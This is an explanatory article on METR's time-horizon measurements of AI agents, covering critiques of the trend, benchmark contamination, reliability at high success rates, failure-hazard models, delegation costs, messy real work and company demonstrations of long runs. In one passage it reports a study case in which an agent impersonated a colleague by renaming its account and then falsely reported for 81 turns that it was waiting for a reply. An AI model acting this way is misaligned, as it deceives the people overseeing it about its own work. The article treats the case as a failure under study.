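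They also plotted the agents' ability scores directly, without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than the researchers' own corrected horizons did. METR's chart seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. An agent's ability score depends on its results across the whole suite, so one flat stretch does not distort it much.

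None of this undermines the exponential trend. Fitting the curves does not involve release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the growth that appears when METR plots horizons against release dates. But if difficulty flattens out again on longer tasks, a straight-line fit will not show it.

### Could companies train for the chart?

In *How to game the METR plot*, the blogger shash42 (2025) objected that the progress of 2025 rested on very few tasks. The longest horizons that year were between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Solving one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon.

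Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took one to two hours, yet its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had, for safety reasons, avoided training the model in hacking. If so, that decision lowered the model's horizon for software work in general.

The topics were also public, because the HCAST paper describes each task. A company that wanted a longer horizon could generate similar tasks for training or buy them from a data supplier. shash42 did not accuse anyone of doing this. AI companies already had good commercial reasons to train on machine learning and cybersecurity, and doing so would affect the chart in the same way.

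Training on the tasks themselves would be worse. According to Transformer's critique, almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original suite carry some risk of this, and models could have seen solutions to around a third in their training data. METR's own count for version 1.1 is lower, at 34 of the 228 tasks (about 15%) with public instructions and solutions.

Barry tested whether these public tasks inflate the results by leaving them out. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Barry thought the scores were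 probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems. Even so, a handful of tasks accounted for 40% of the model's horizon, which supports shash42's point about small numbers whether or not anyone trained on them.

shash42's other argument was that the method produces a smooth trend almost automatically. Taking only each model's overall success rate, and assuming the same slope for all of them, was enough to reproduce the trend without knowing which tasks a model had solved. That is true, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Kwa describes the time horizon in much the same way, as a means of converting a benchmark result into human terms. And a reader replied to shash42 that one more solved task continues the trend only if it comes at the right time. Had models taken three years to make the progress they made in one, the same method would have shown much slower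 growth.

shash42 also suspected that the link between task length and success came mostly from SWAA, the set of tasks that take seconds. Another reader removed those tasks and found that the average success rate still fell by 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of length, compared with 7.2 before. The link became looser, however. Task length had explained 83% of the variation in success between tasks, and without SWAA it explained 51%. A METR employee, speaking personally, added that many other curves give the same exponential trend, including a deliberately silly one.

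Defenders of the chart also point to other benchmarks on which horizons grow exponentially. Nathan Witkin, who wrote the critique in Transformer, replied there that these are not independent evidence, because many of them use guessed human times and AI companies train hard for all of them. Guessed times mainly affect the level of the horizons, but training for the benchmarks could also affect how fast the horizons grow. None of the statistical reanalyses deals with the training problem, because they all start from the agents' scores.

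Even if METR keeps its tasks private, a company can train an agent on similar ones, such as other hacking contests. This training does make the agent better at hacking contests. Its longer time horizon therefore correctly measures progress in the subjects the company chose to train, but it may be weak evidence of progress in other subjects.

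## What success rates imply for unattended work

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours will fail about half of the ten-hour tasks it attempts. Kwa, writing for METR, warns that a 50% horizon does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot.

### When a 50% success rate is enough

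A 50% success rate can be enough if failures do little harm and are easy to see, and the agent can try again. Suppose a programmer wants to speed up a slow program and already has a test that checks its output and measures its speed. An agent can work on this overnight with nobody watching. If it fails, the programmer will see that from the test in the morning and will have paid only for the computing. An agent that pays invoices or answers customers has no such test, and its mistakes may affect other people before anyone notices them.

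Agents often fail to notice their own mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They had Claude read the complete record of each run and find the earliest error that led to the failure. In half of the runs, this error came within the first 18% of the run. In 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often agents fail or how often they catch their mistakes in time.

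Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Its messages would have looked normal to anyone who only skimmed them.

Retrying a failed task helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If it has an even chance on each attempt at the rest, its overall success rate is 50%, but two thirds of its failures are on tasks it never solves. After one failure, a second attempt at the same task has only a one in six chance of success. Three attempts solve 62.5% of the tasks, compared with 87.5% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance. No number of attempts would solve more than two thirds,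 so changing the instructions or using a different agent may be more useful than a fourth attempt.

### Horizons at 80% and 99%

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. An early version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The difference can be larger. Barry's March 2026 note for METR implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon is 12 hours.

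The 80% figure comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% figure, so it is not a fully separate measurement. Better results on hard tasks can make that curve shallower and lower the 80% horizon, and failures on easy tasks also lower it. Without its failures on tasks under 15 minutes, Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of over two hours, nearly twice as long. Fitting other reasonable curves raises recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

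In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argued that METR's figures are too high by roughly a factor of ten because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length and don't account for how much difficulty varies. Barry's results make so large an error doubtful, at least for the average success rate on METR's own tasks. One of Barry's methods, which averages results near each task length without assuming any particular curve, puts the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 67 minutes, close to METR's 70.

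METR says it does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and time. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, whereas version 1.1 of the suite has 228 tasks in total. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so even a perfect score on 300 tasks would only just establish, with 95% confidence, that an agent fails less than 1% of the time.

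The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible because of scoring mistakes, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others, since the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days in the original study. But the growth rate alone isn't enough to calculate how long the 99% horizon is today.

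### The half-life model

One way to estimate horizons at high success rates is to assume a simple rule for how agents fail. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, however far into the task it is. Let *q* be its chance of getting through one minute. Its chance of completing a task of *t* minutes is then *q* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *q*^*t*. At the 50% horizon, T50, this chance is 0.5, which gives:

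success rate = 0.5^(*t*/T50)

The same formula describes radioactive decay, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is T50 multiplied by ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work may not be able to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting both days right. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

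If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as they have recently, the model predicts that the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about six months and the 99% horizon will reach it in about 22 months.

For GPT-5's original 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while METR's figure was 25 minutes. The model also predicts 9% success on eight-hour tasks, compared with about 26% from METR's logistic curve. So the half-life model seems to overestimate success on short tasks and underestimate it on long ones.

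Part of this difference may come from METR's curve fitting. METR published the 25-minute figure before it corrected the regularization mistake, which had generally lowered 80% horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) later refitted the same data and got a steeper curve for GPT-5. With the 50% horizon kept at 137 minutes, that curve gives an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes and 20% success on eight-hour tasks. Compared with this curve, the half-life model's 80% horizon is nearly right, but its predicted success rates on long tasks are still too low.

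People's results depart from the model much more clearly. METR's baseliners succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their chance of failing had stayed constant over time, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the average may combine people of very different ability.

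### The Weibull model and Ord's change of mind

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that agents probably do not have a constant half-life. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with the Weibull model, which statisticians often use to describe how long machines or patients survive. It adds one number, *k*, to the half-life formula:

success rate = 0.5^((*t*/T50)^*k*)

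If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model again. If *k* is below 1, the hazard rate (the chance that an agent that has not failed yet will fail in the next minute) falls as a task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rate rises.

Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model. Most were around 0.6, and they hardly changed as models improved. For people, *k* was about 0.37, which predicts 22% success for METR's baseliners on 12-hour tasks, close to their actual results.

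The table applies the three formulas to GPT-5, using its original 50% horizon of 137 minutes, a typical *k* of 0.6 and METR's original logistic curve.

| Prediction for GPT-5 | Half-life | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 21 minutes | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 7 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 9% | 23% | 26% |

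The Weibull and logistic curves are similar at 80% and on long tasks, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a quarter as long as the logistic's. Ord cites a twentyfold difference between the two. The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as a more plausible account of how agents fail. The data are not enough to show which curve is right, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A company that promises 99% reliability therefore needs its own evidence, because it cannot infer that reliability from a 50% horizon.

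### Why the risk may not fall within a task

METR's success rates compare short tasks with different, longer tasks, and do not measure when an agent went wrong within any one of them. They therefore do not support watching an agent closely for the first part of a long job and then leaving it alone, which people could do if risk fell as a task went on.

An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a constant 60% chance in each hour of a hard one.

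| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 3% | 34% | 14% |

The success rate across all tasks falls more and more slowly as tasks get longer, because the agent fails nearly all the longer hard tasks and almost all of its remaining successes are on easy ones. The slowing decline therefore doesn't show that the agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works. Ord (2025) had already warned in a footnote that a mixture of tasks could have this effect.

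Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a logistic curve is equally consistent with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is only about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its curve can't show which way the risk changes. A Weibull *k* of 0.6 can't show this either, because it sets only a lower limit on the *k* within a task. Collecting more tasks would not help, since even a perfectly measured curve would be consistent with all three patterns.

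Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. In the example, two independent runs of a one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if the task is easy and 16% of the time if it is hard, or 48.5% on average. Single runs of two-hour tasks succeed at the same rate, as they must whenever the risk of failure is constant within each task. Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed more often than one run of a two-hour task if the risk rises during a task, and less often if it falls.

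METR's finding about GPT-5 allows a rough version of this test. If GPT-5 always solves a third of tasks near its horizon, has an even chance on another third, and always fails the rest, two runs at the same task both succeed about 42% of the time. METR's original curve predicts 36% success on tasks twice as long. The difference suggests that the risk rises, though the thirds are too approximate to prove it.

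Zhao ran a fuller version of the test on METR's individual runs, comparing runs started at different times because those started together might tend to fail together. The results pointed to a rising risk for all five leading models in the original data, and for three of the five models with enough suitable runs in version 1.1. None of the main analyses showed a clearly falling risk. But the evidence for a rising risk disappeared in version 1.1 when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

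The test also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Results recorded only at the end of each run generally can't show whether this is true, so Zhao tested it on a puzzle that a program could check at every step. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to calculate a chain of numbers from lists in its instructions. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same chain continued to 48 steps, it got the first 24 right in only 573. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had the same problem with longer chains.

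Longer lists in the instructions were the largest cause. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a long task as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. This suggests splitting long jobs at points where someone can verify the work, although the experiment used only two models and a simple puzzle. For realistic agent tasks, researchers would need to record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, ideally using shorter and longer versions of the same task. Until they do, an agent's success in the first hour is not a strong reason to stop monitoring it.

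### What delegating a task costs

Whether to delegate a task depends on the cost of failure as well as its probability. Suppose a person checks the agent's result and does the task from scratch after finding an error. Assume also that the person never rejects good work. The expected cost of delegating is then:

*A* + *C* + (1 − *p*) × [*d* × *H* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

Here *A* is the cost of setting up and running the agent, *C* is the cost of checking, *p* is the success rate, *d* is the share of failures that the check catches, and *L* is the loss from an uncaught error. Delegating is worthwhile if the total is less than *H*, the cost of having a person do the task.

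For a two-hour task done by someone who costs $100 an hour, *H* is $200. The agent costs $10, and a 15-minute check costs $25 and catches 90% of failures. With a 50% success rate and a loss of $1,000 from an undetected error, the expected cost of delegating is 10 + 25 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 1,000), or $175, which is $25 less than doing the task by hand. If the check caught only half of the failures, the expected cost would rise to $335.

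The next table compares checking the result with accepting it unchecked. In the unchecked columns, *C* and *d* are both zero.

| Success rate | Checked, $1,000 loss | Unchecked, $1,000 loss | Checked, $10,000 loss | Unchecked, $10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $175 | $510 | $625 | $5,010 |
| 80% | $91 | $210 | $271 | $2,010 |
| 99% | $38 | $20 | $47 | $110 |

At a 50% success rate, delegating is worthwhile only with the check and when an error costs $1,000. At 99%, delegating is worthwhile in every case, and when an error costs $1,000, the check costs more than it saves. Without a check, the agent needs a success rate above 81% to beat the person when an error costs $1,000, and above 98% when an error costs $10,000. The 98% threshold matches Kwa's figure for tasks where mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

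The case for using the agent is much stronger if a free automatic test catches every failure. A single attempt with a 50% chance of success then has an expected cost of $10 plus half of $200, or $110. With up to three attempts, the expected cost is about $94 given GPT-5's pattern of results, but it would be about $43 if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

A person needs more time to check a week of an agent's work than an hour of it, and may struggle to find a mistake the agent made early on. Kwa expects that an agent needing half as many interventions would probably fail in more complex ways, and that each failure would take more human labour to fix. Doubling the time horizon therefore doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over.

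The success rate in the formula should also come from tasks like the one being delegated. A team that knows which jobs its agent almost always completes can delegate those and keep for itself the jobs the agent almost always fails. An agent with an average success rate of 50% may be reliable enough for part of the work, but the team has to identify that part from its own records because a time horizon gives only the average.

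## How far test tasks resemble real work

An agent that passed every task in METR's suite could still do badly in an ordinary software job. METR's tasks differ from most paid work in at least four ways:

| | METR's test tasks | Most paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The instructions and files contain everything the agent needs | Much of it exists only in old messages and colleagues' memories |
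| Goal | The task states what counts as success | The goal may be vague, or change halfway through |
| Judging | A program scores the result | People decide whether they can use the result, sometimes months later |
| Human time | Comes from skilled people new to the project | Staff who know the project often work much faster |

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, makes much the same comparison. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks. They treat it as an open question whether human times on a benchmark carry over to messier use.

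Some of these differences are hard to avoid in any test. Failing a task with confusing instructions shows little about an agent's ability, so METR rewrote or removed such tasks for version 1.1. Employees also get confusing instructions, and they have to find out what their manager meant.

### Newcomers' times and employees' times

Kwa and colleagues report that METR's baseliners average about five years of relevant experience. Such people can still be much slower when they don't know the project. On METR's own issues, for example, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

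A manager comparing an agent with the engineer who built the system therefore has to shorten the time horizon. If the same ratios held everywhere, 27 hours of a newcomer's time would equal 1.5 to 5.4 hours of a maintainer's. But the ratios come from only a handful of issues, and the ratio is probably smaller for long tasks, where a newcomer has time to learn the code. For a prototype, or a program that nobody at the company has worked on, the newcomer's time is already the right comparison.

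The growth rate can also depend on whose time is used. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software issues, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. One possible reason is that the annotators, who assumed some knowledge of the code, underestimated a newcomer's time most on the easy issues.

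If time labels understate short tasks by a larger factor than long ones, the measured trend is too fast. Suppose an old model can do issues marked as five minutes and a new one can do issues marked as four hours. By those labels, the time horizon rose 48-fold, or 5.6 doublings. If newcomers would need 30 minutes and five hours for the same issues, the rise is only tenfold, or 3.3 doublings.

### Messiness

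METR uses "messiness" to describe the features of real work that clean test tasks lack. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 of these features, such as being new to the person doing the task, depending on a limited resource, and taking place in an environment that changes during the work. They scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task by counting how many of the features it had. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

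Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. For an agent with GPT-5's slope, making a task about one and a half times as long would also lower the success rate from 50% to 42%. A research paper at the low end of the range has almost six more factors than METR's average task, which would cut the horizon to about a tenth. This estimate is rough because it extends the pattern beyond the messiest task in the suite, but it suggests that a ten-hour horizon on clean tasks could become an hour or less on much messier work of the same length.

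The trend in agents' performance held up better. When Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy group, agents improved at similar rates on both, and progress on the messier group showed no sign of levelling off. But every task in the suite was scored automatically, so the messier group was messy only by the suite's standards.

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 failures compared with GPT-4's eight, though it was failing at harder tasks. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given.

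In a 2026 analysis of METR's data, a researcher tried to find out which task features matter for newer models, with little success. The researcher put GPT-5.4 inside the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task and had it mark about 25 factors, mostly as present or absent. The factors included whether the agent could check its own score with little effort, whether known approaches were enough, and whether the task resembled what AI companies train on. For each task, the researcher then subtracted the success rate predicted by each model's fitted time-horizon curve from the model's actual rate, and averaged the difference over four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

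If easy checking helped agents, they should have scored above the curve on tasks that are easy to check. The three factors the researcher picked in advance as most promising all had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the wrong direction. Among the other factors, only whether known approaches were sufficient had an effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one of three measures.

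This null result doesn't show that ease of checking is unimportant, because every task in the data has automatic scoring. The analysis could compare tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are slightly harder to check, but not with tasks that no program can check. The researcher still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of work than others, and suspects that much of the difference depends on how closely the work resembles the training tasks and whether agents can improve a result in small steps.

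### Code that passes and code that people accept

Automatic scoring usually measures less than an employer would care about. Tests can show that a program gives the right output, but not whether colleagues will be able to understand and maintain it. Holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the result is good enough to use, covers both.

In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge into the project. It often lacked tests or documentation, or was poorly written. METR estimated that the passing code would need another 20 to 30 minutes of human work, about a third of the time an experienced developer needs for the whole task. An agent that produces no mergeable code could therefore still save much of the work, if a developer finished the code.

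Newer agents did better in METR's March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, where maintainers were willing to merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR presented this as a warning against reading benchmark scores naively, and did not claim it was the best the agents could do. People's code often goes through several rounds of review before a maintainer accepts it, and an agent given similar comments might fix many of the faults.

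Without that feedback, a moderate rejection rate can greatly shorten the horizon. Suppose maintainers would merge 60% of GPT-5's passing work, whatever the length of the task. For half of all its attempts to be usable, 83% would have to pass the tests. On GPT-5's original fitted line, the pass rate is 83% for 19-minute tasks and 50% for 137-minute tasks, so the horizon would fall from 137 minutes to 19. If maintainers would merge less than half of the passing work, there would be no 50% horizon, because even an agent that passed every test would have most of its work rejected. Maintainers may well accept a larger share of the work on short tasks, which would reduce the effect. But a horizon based on tests can still be seven times as long as one based on usable work without either being wrong.

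A passing score can also mislead because the agent may not have fixed the issue, or may have fixed it from memory. Chen and colleagues cite research that found a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into the training data.

### Tasks that no program can score

METR's evaluations in 2026 increasingly included work that calls for judgement. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. It sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which information to put first and which measures of success to focus on. An agent doesn't have to choose a measure of success when a program scores the task.

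The contrast was sharper by November. Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation tasks, leading models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They also gave models AI research tasks whose results only a person can judge.

One of these was to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, with METR's staff scoring the designs. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Yet the staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough for METR to use. Newsroom America reports more harshly that METR's employees considered none of them useful. Faisal's wording is easier to reconcile with the rating, because a competent design may still not be worth running for a research group that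 already has better ideas.

The rise from clearly below to borderline above in one year is real progress, but it is hard to compare with the growth of time horizons because the ratings have no unit. They can't show whether the models covered half the distance to a good METR researcher or a tenth of it.

Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, METR (2026) included a test of this skill, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), among the five tasks it gave Claude Opus 5.5 before release. LMCA contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, collected by the nonprofit Redwood Research. Experts and the model both rate how good each argument is, and the test compares their ratings.

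This turns a matter of judgement into a number by measuring agreement with experts, so a model that spotted a flaw the experts had missed would lose points. That is a minor problem while models are clearly worse than the experts, but it will become serious if they catch up. Rating an argument is also easier to test than producing a good one, but producing one is closer to what a researcher does.

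METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on LMCA and on Sunlight, a task in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. A third task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can check a speedrun with a clock and a test of the finished model. METR (2026) later called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, based mainly on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic. It limited this judgement to verifiable tasks, meaning those with results that are easy to check.

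Most human times in METR's new suite are estimates, and METR has only a few tasks that call for judgement. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", as Faisal reports. The weakness probably isn't specific to METR's choice of tasks, since the models Hong tried on Epoch AI's own work also fell short.

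### A constant lag or a widening gap

Agents are clearly worse at work that is hard to check, and people disagree about whether agents are improving at it as fast as they are at coding. If they are, their performance on hard-to-check work will improve along the same curve as coding, some years later. If training on checkable tasks mainly improves performance on checkable tasks, the gap will keep growing.

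Early support for the first view came from a comparison of subjects. In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. The horizons differed by more than a factor of 100. They were an hour or more on many reasoning and coding benchmarks, but about two minutes on operating ordinary software through the screen, perhaps partly because the agents had poor tools for it. The growth rates were generally similar to the seven-month doubling time METR had found in software. A ten-hour horizon in software is therefore almost no evidence of the horizon in another field, though it may be some evidence of how fast the horizon there is growing. METR's comparison shows that growth carries over between subjects, but because all nine benchmarks produce scores, it doesn't show whether growth also carries over to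 work without a clear measure of success.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues most fully that the gap is a lag of a couple of years. Todd argues that tasks are checkable to different degrees. A company can still train a model on work that takes a month to judge, though more slowly, and some of what the model learns from easy-to-check tasks carries over to the rest. Models' ratings on LMCA have improved steadily for three years, and at the rate since 2023 they would match the experts' in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Todd also cites a test of research taste, on which progress sped up around the start of 2026. In this test, a model that better judges which experiments to run needs less computing to reach the same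 result.

These examples show that progress on hard-to-check work has not stopped, but they are weaker evidence that it is as fast as progress on easily checked work. Todd could plot legal work and research taste only because someone had found a way to score them, so the examples are probably easier to check than most work of this kind. Todd grants that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

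The gap may be widening because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This works well when a program can score millions of attempts. It is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. If much of the recent speed-up came from this kind of training, it may not extend far to work that is hard to score.

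Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* contains some evidence for this. The three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no speed-up. Models attempt WeirdML without outside tools, a setup that companies have not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI warned that the speed-up might therefore be less general than it looks, but also that WeirdML had too little early data to show a change reliably. Naam also finds a widening gap in OpenAI's figures for its own staff's work, though only over a few months in 2026.

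Agents' time horizon could be much shorter on hard-to-score tasks than on checkable ones. As an invented example, suppose the horizon on checkable tasks is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and the horizon on hard-to-score tasks is two years behind. Two years is 6.7 doublings, so the horizon on hard-to-score tasks would be about a hundredth as long, or 16 minutes.

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
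|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks | 27 hours | 272 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| Hard-to-score tasks, doubling every 3.6 months | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours | 27 hours |
| Hard-to-score tasks, doubling every 7 months | 16 minutes | 52 minutes | 2.9 hours |

Even if both horizons grow at the same rate, the horizon for checkable work stays a hundred times as long as the one for hard-to-score work, which reaches each length two years later. At the slower growth rate, the hard-to-score horizon would take almost four years to reach 27 hours, and the checkable horizon would be far longer by then.

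Scores on hard-to-score tasks would rise under either view, since the horizon grows in both of the lower rows, so researchers would have to compare growth rates. They would need a fixed set of hard-to-score tasks with measured human times, and experts who score the results without knowing whether a person or an agent produced them. Many models from the past few years are still available, so researchers could run them on these tasks and calculate a doubling time without waiting years for new ones. A doubling time near 3.6 months would support the lag, and one of seven months or more would support the widening gap.

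Even a matching growth rate on hard-to-score tasks wouldn't show that skill at checkable tasks carries over to them, because companies may also be paying experts to grade harder work and training models on those grades. An AI company could test this by training a model only on checkable tasks, saving copies before, during and after the training, and giving each copy the hard-to-score tasks. If later copies did better on those tasks, training on checkable tasks would be enough to improve hard-to-score work. If later copies improved only at coding and mathematics, progress on other work would depend on how much expert grading the company could afford.

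## What demonstrations of long runs prove

A company's announcement that its agent worked for 30 hours, or built a compiler in two weeks, shows that the feat is possible but doesn't give a success rate.

The best-known announcements of 2025 were about how long a model had run. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that the company had seen the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours". The longest horizon in METR's headline figures at the time was GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours* (Edwards, 2025) noted that Anthropic gave no specific details of the tasks. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* (Nolan, 2025) added that the model had built an entire application with minimal oversight, and *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* put the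 output at about 11,000 lines of code. That is roughly six lines a minute, far slower than a language model can write, so most of the 30 hours was probably spent testing, rewriting or waiting.

Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had run for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. When a session nears the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, the model cuts its history down to the most important parts and continues, a technique called compaction. It repeats this until the task is finished. Some agents also stop early to ask a question or report progress, but a short script can restart them. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one that starts a new session whenever the last one ends. An agent can now run for as long as someone pays for it, so a long run proves little.

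Announcements of finished products give outsiders more to examine. In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a processor. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, from the coding-tool company Cursor, described agents that spent close to a week building a web browser.

The newest claims are from autumn 2026. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Claude spent 11 days translating the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) put the time for formalizing the same theorem at 30 hours. According to *Cette IA a créé un tout nouveau système d'exploitation en 8 jours* (Rakt, 2026), the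 new model also created an operating system in eight days.

Six questions help to judge what announcements like these prove.

### How many attempts were made?

Companies announce the runs that worked. If an agent has a 5% chance of completing a project, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The same selection occurs if 20 teams each try a different ambitious project and the company announces the best result.

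Even if an agent succeeds on its only attempt, its success rate could be almost anything. A single success rules out only rates below 5% with 95% confidence, because an agent with a 5% success rate would still succeed on its first try one time in 20. The table shows how many successes in a row would establish a higher rate, and what they would cost at the compiler's price of about $20,000 per attempt.

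| Successes, with no failures | Lowest plausible success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $20,000 |
| 3 | 37% | $60,000 |
| 5 | 55% | $100,000 |
| 14 | 81% | $280,000 |

Nobody is likely to build the same compiler 14 times, and doing so would give the success rate for that compiler, not for other projects of similar size.

Some makers do report failures. According to a summary of Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a single agent could not handle the browser project, so the company switched to a team of agents. Carlini gave the compiler project to a series of Claude models. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. The earlier models' failures show that the ability was new in Opus 4.6, but not how often Opus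 4.6 would succeed if the project were repeated.

### Who wrote the specification and the tests?

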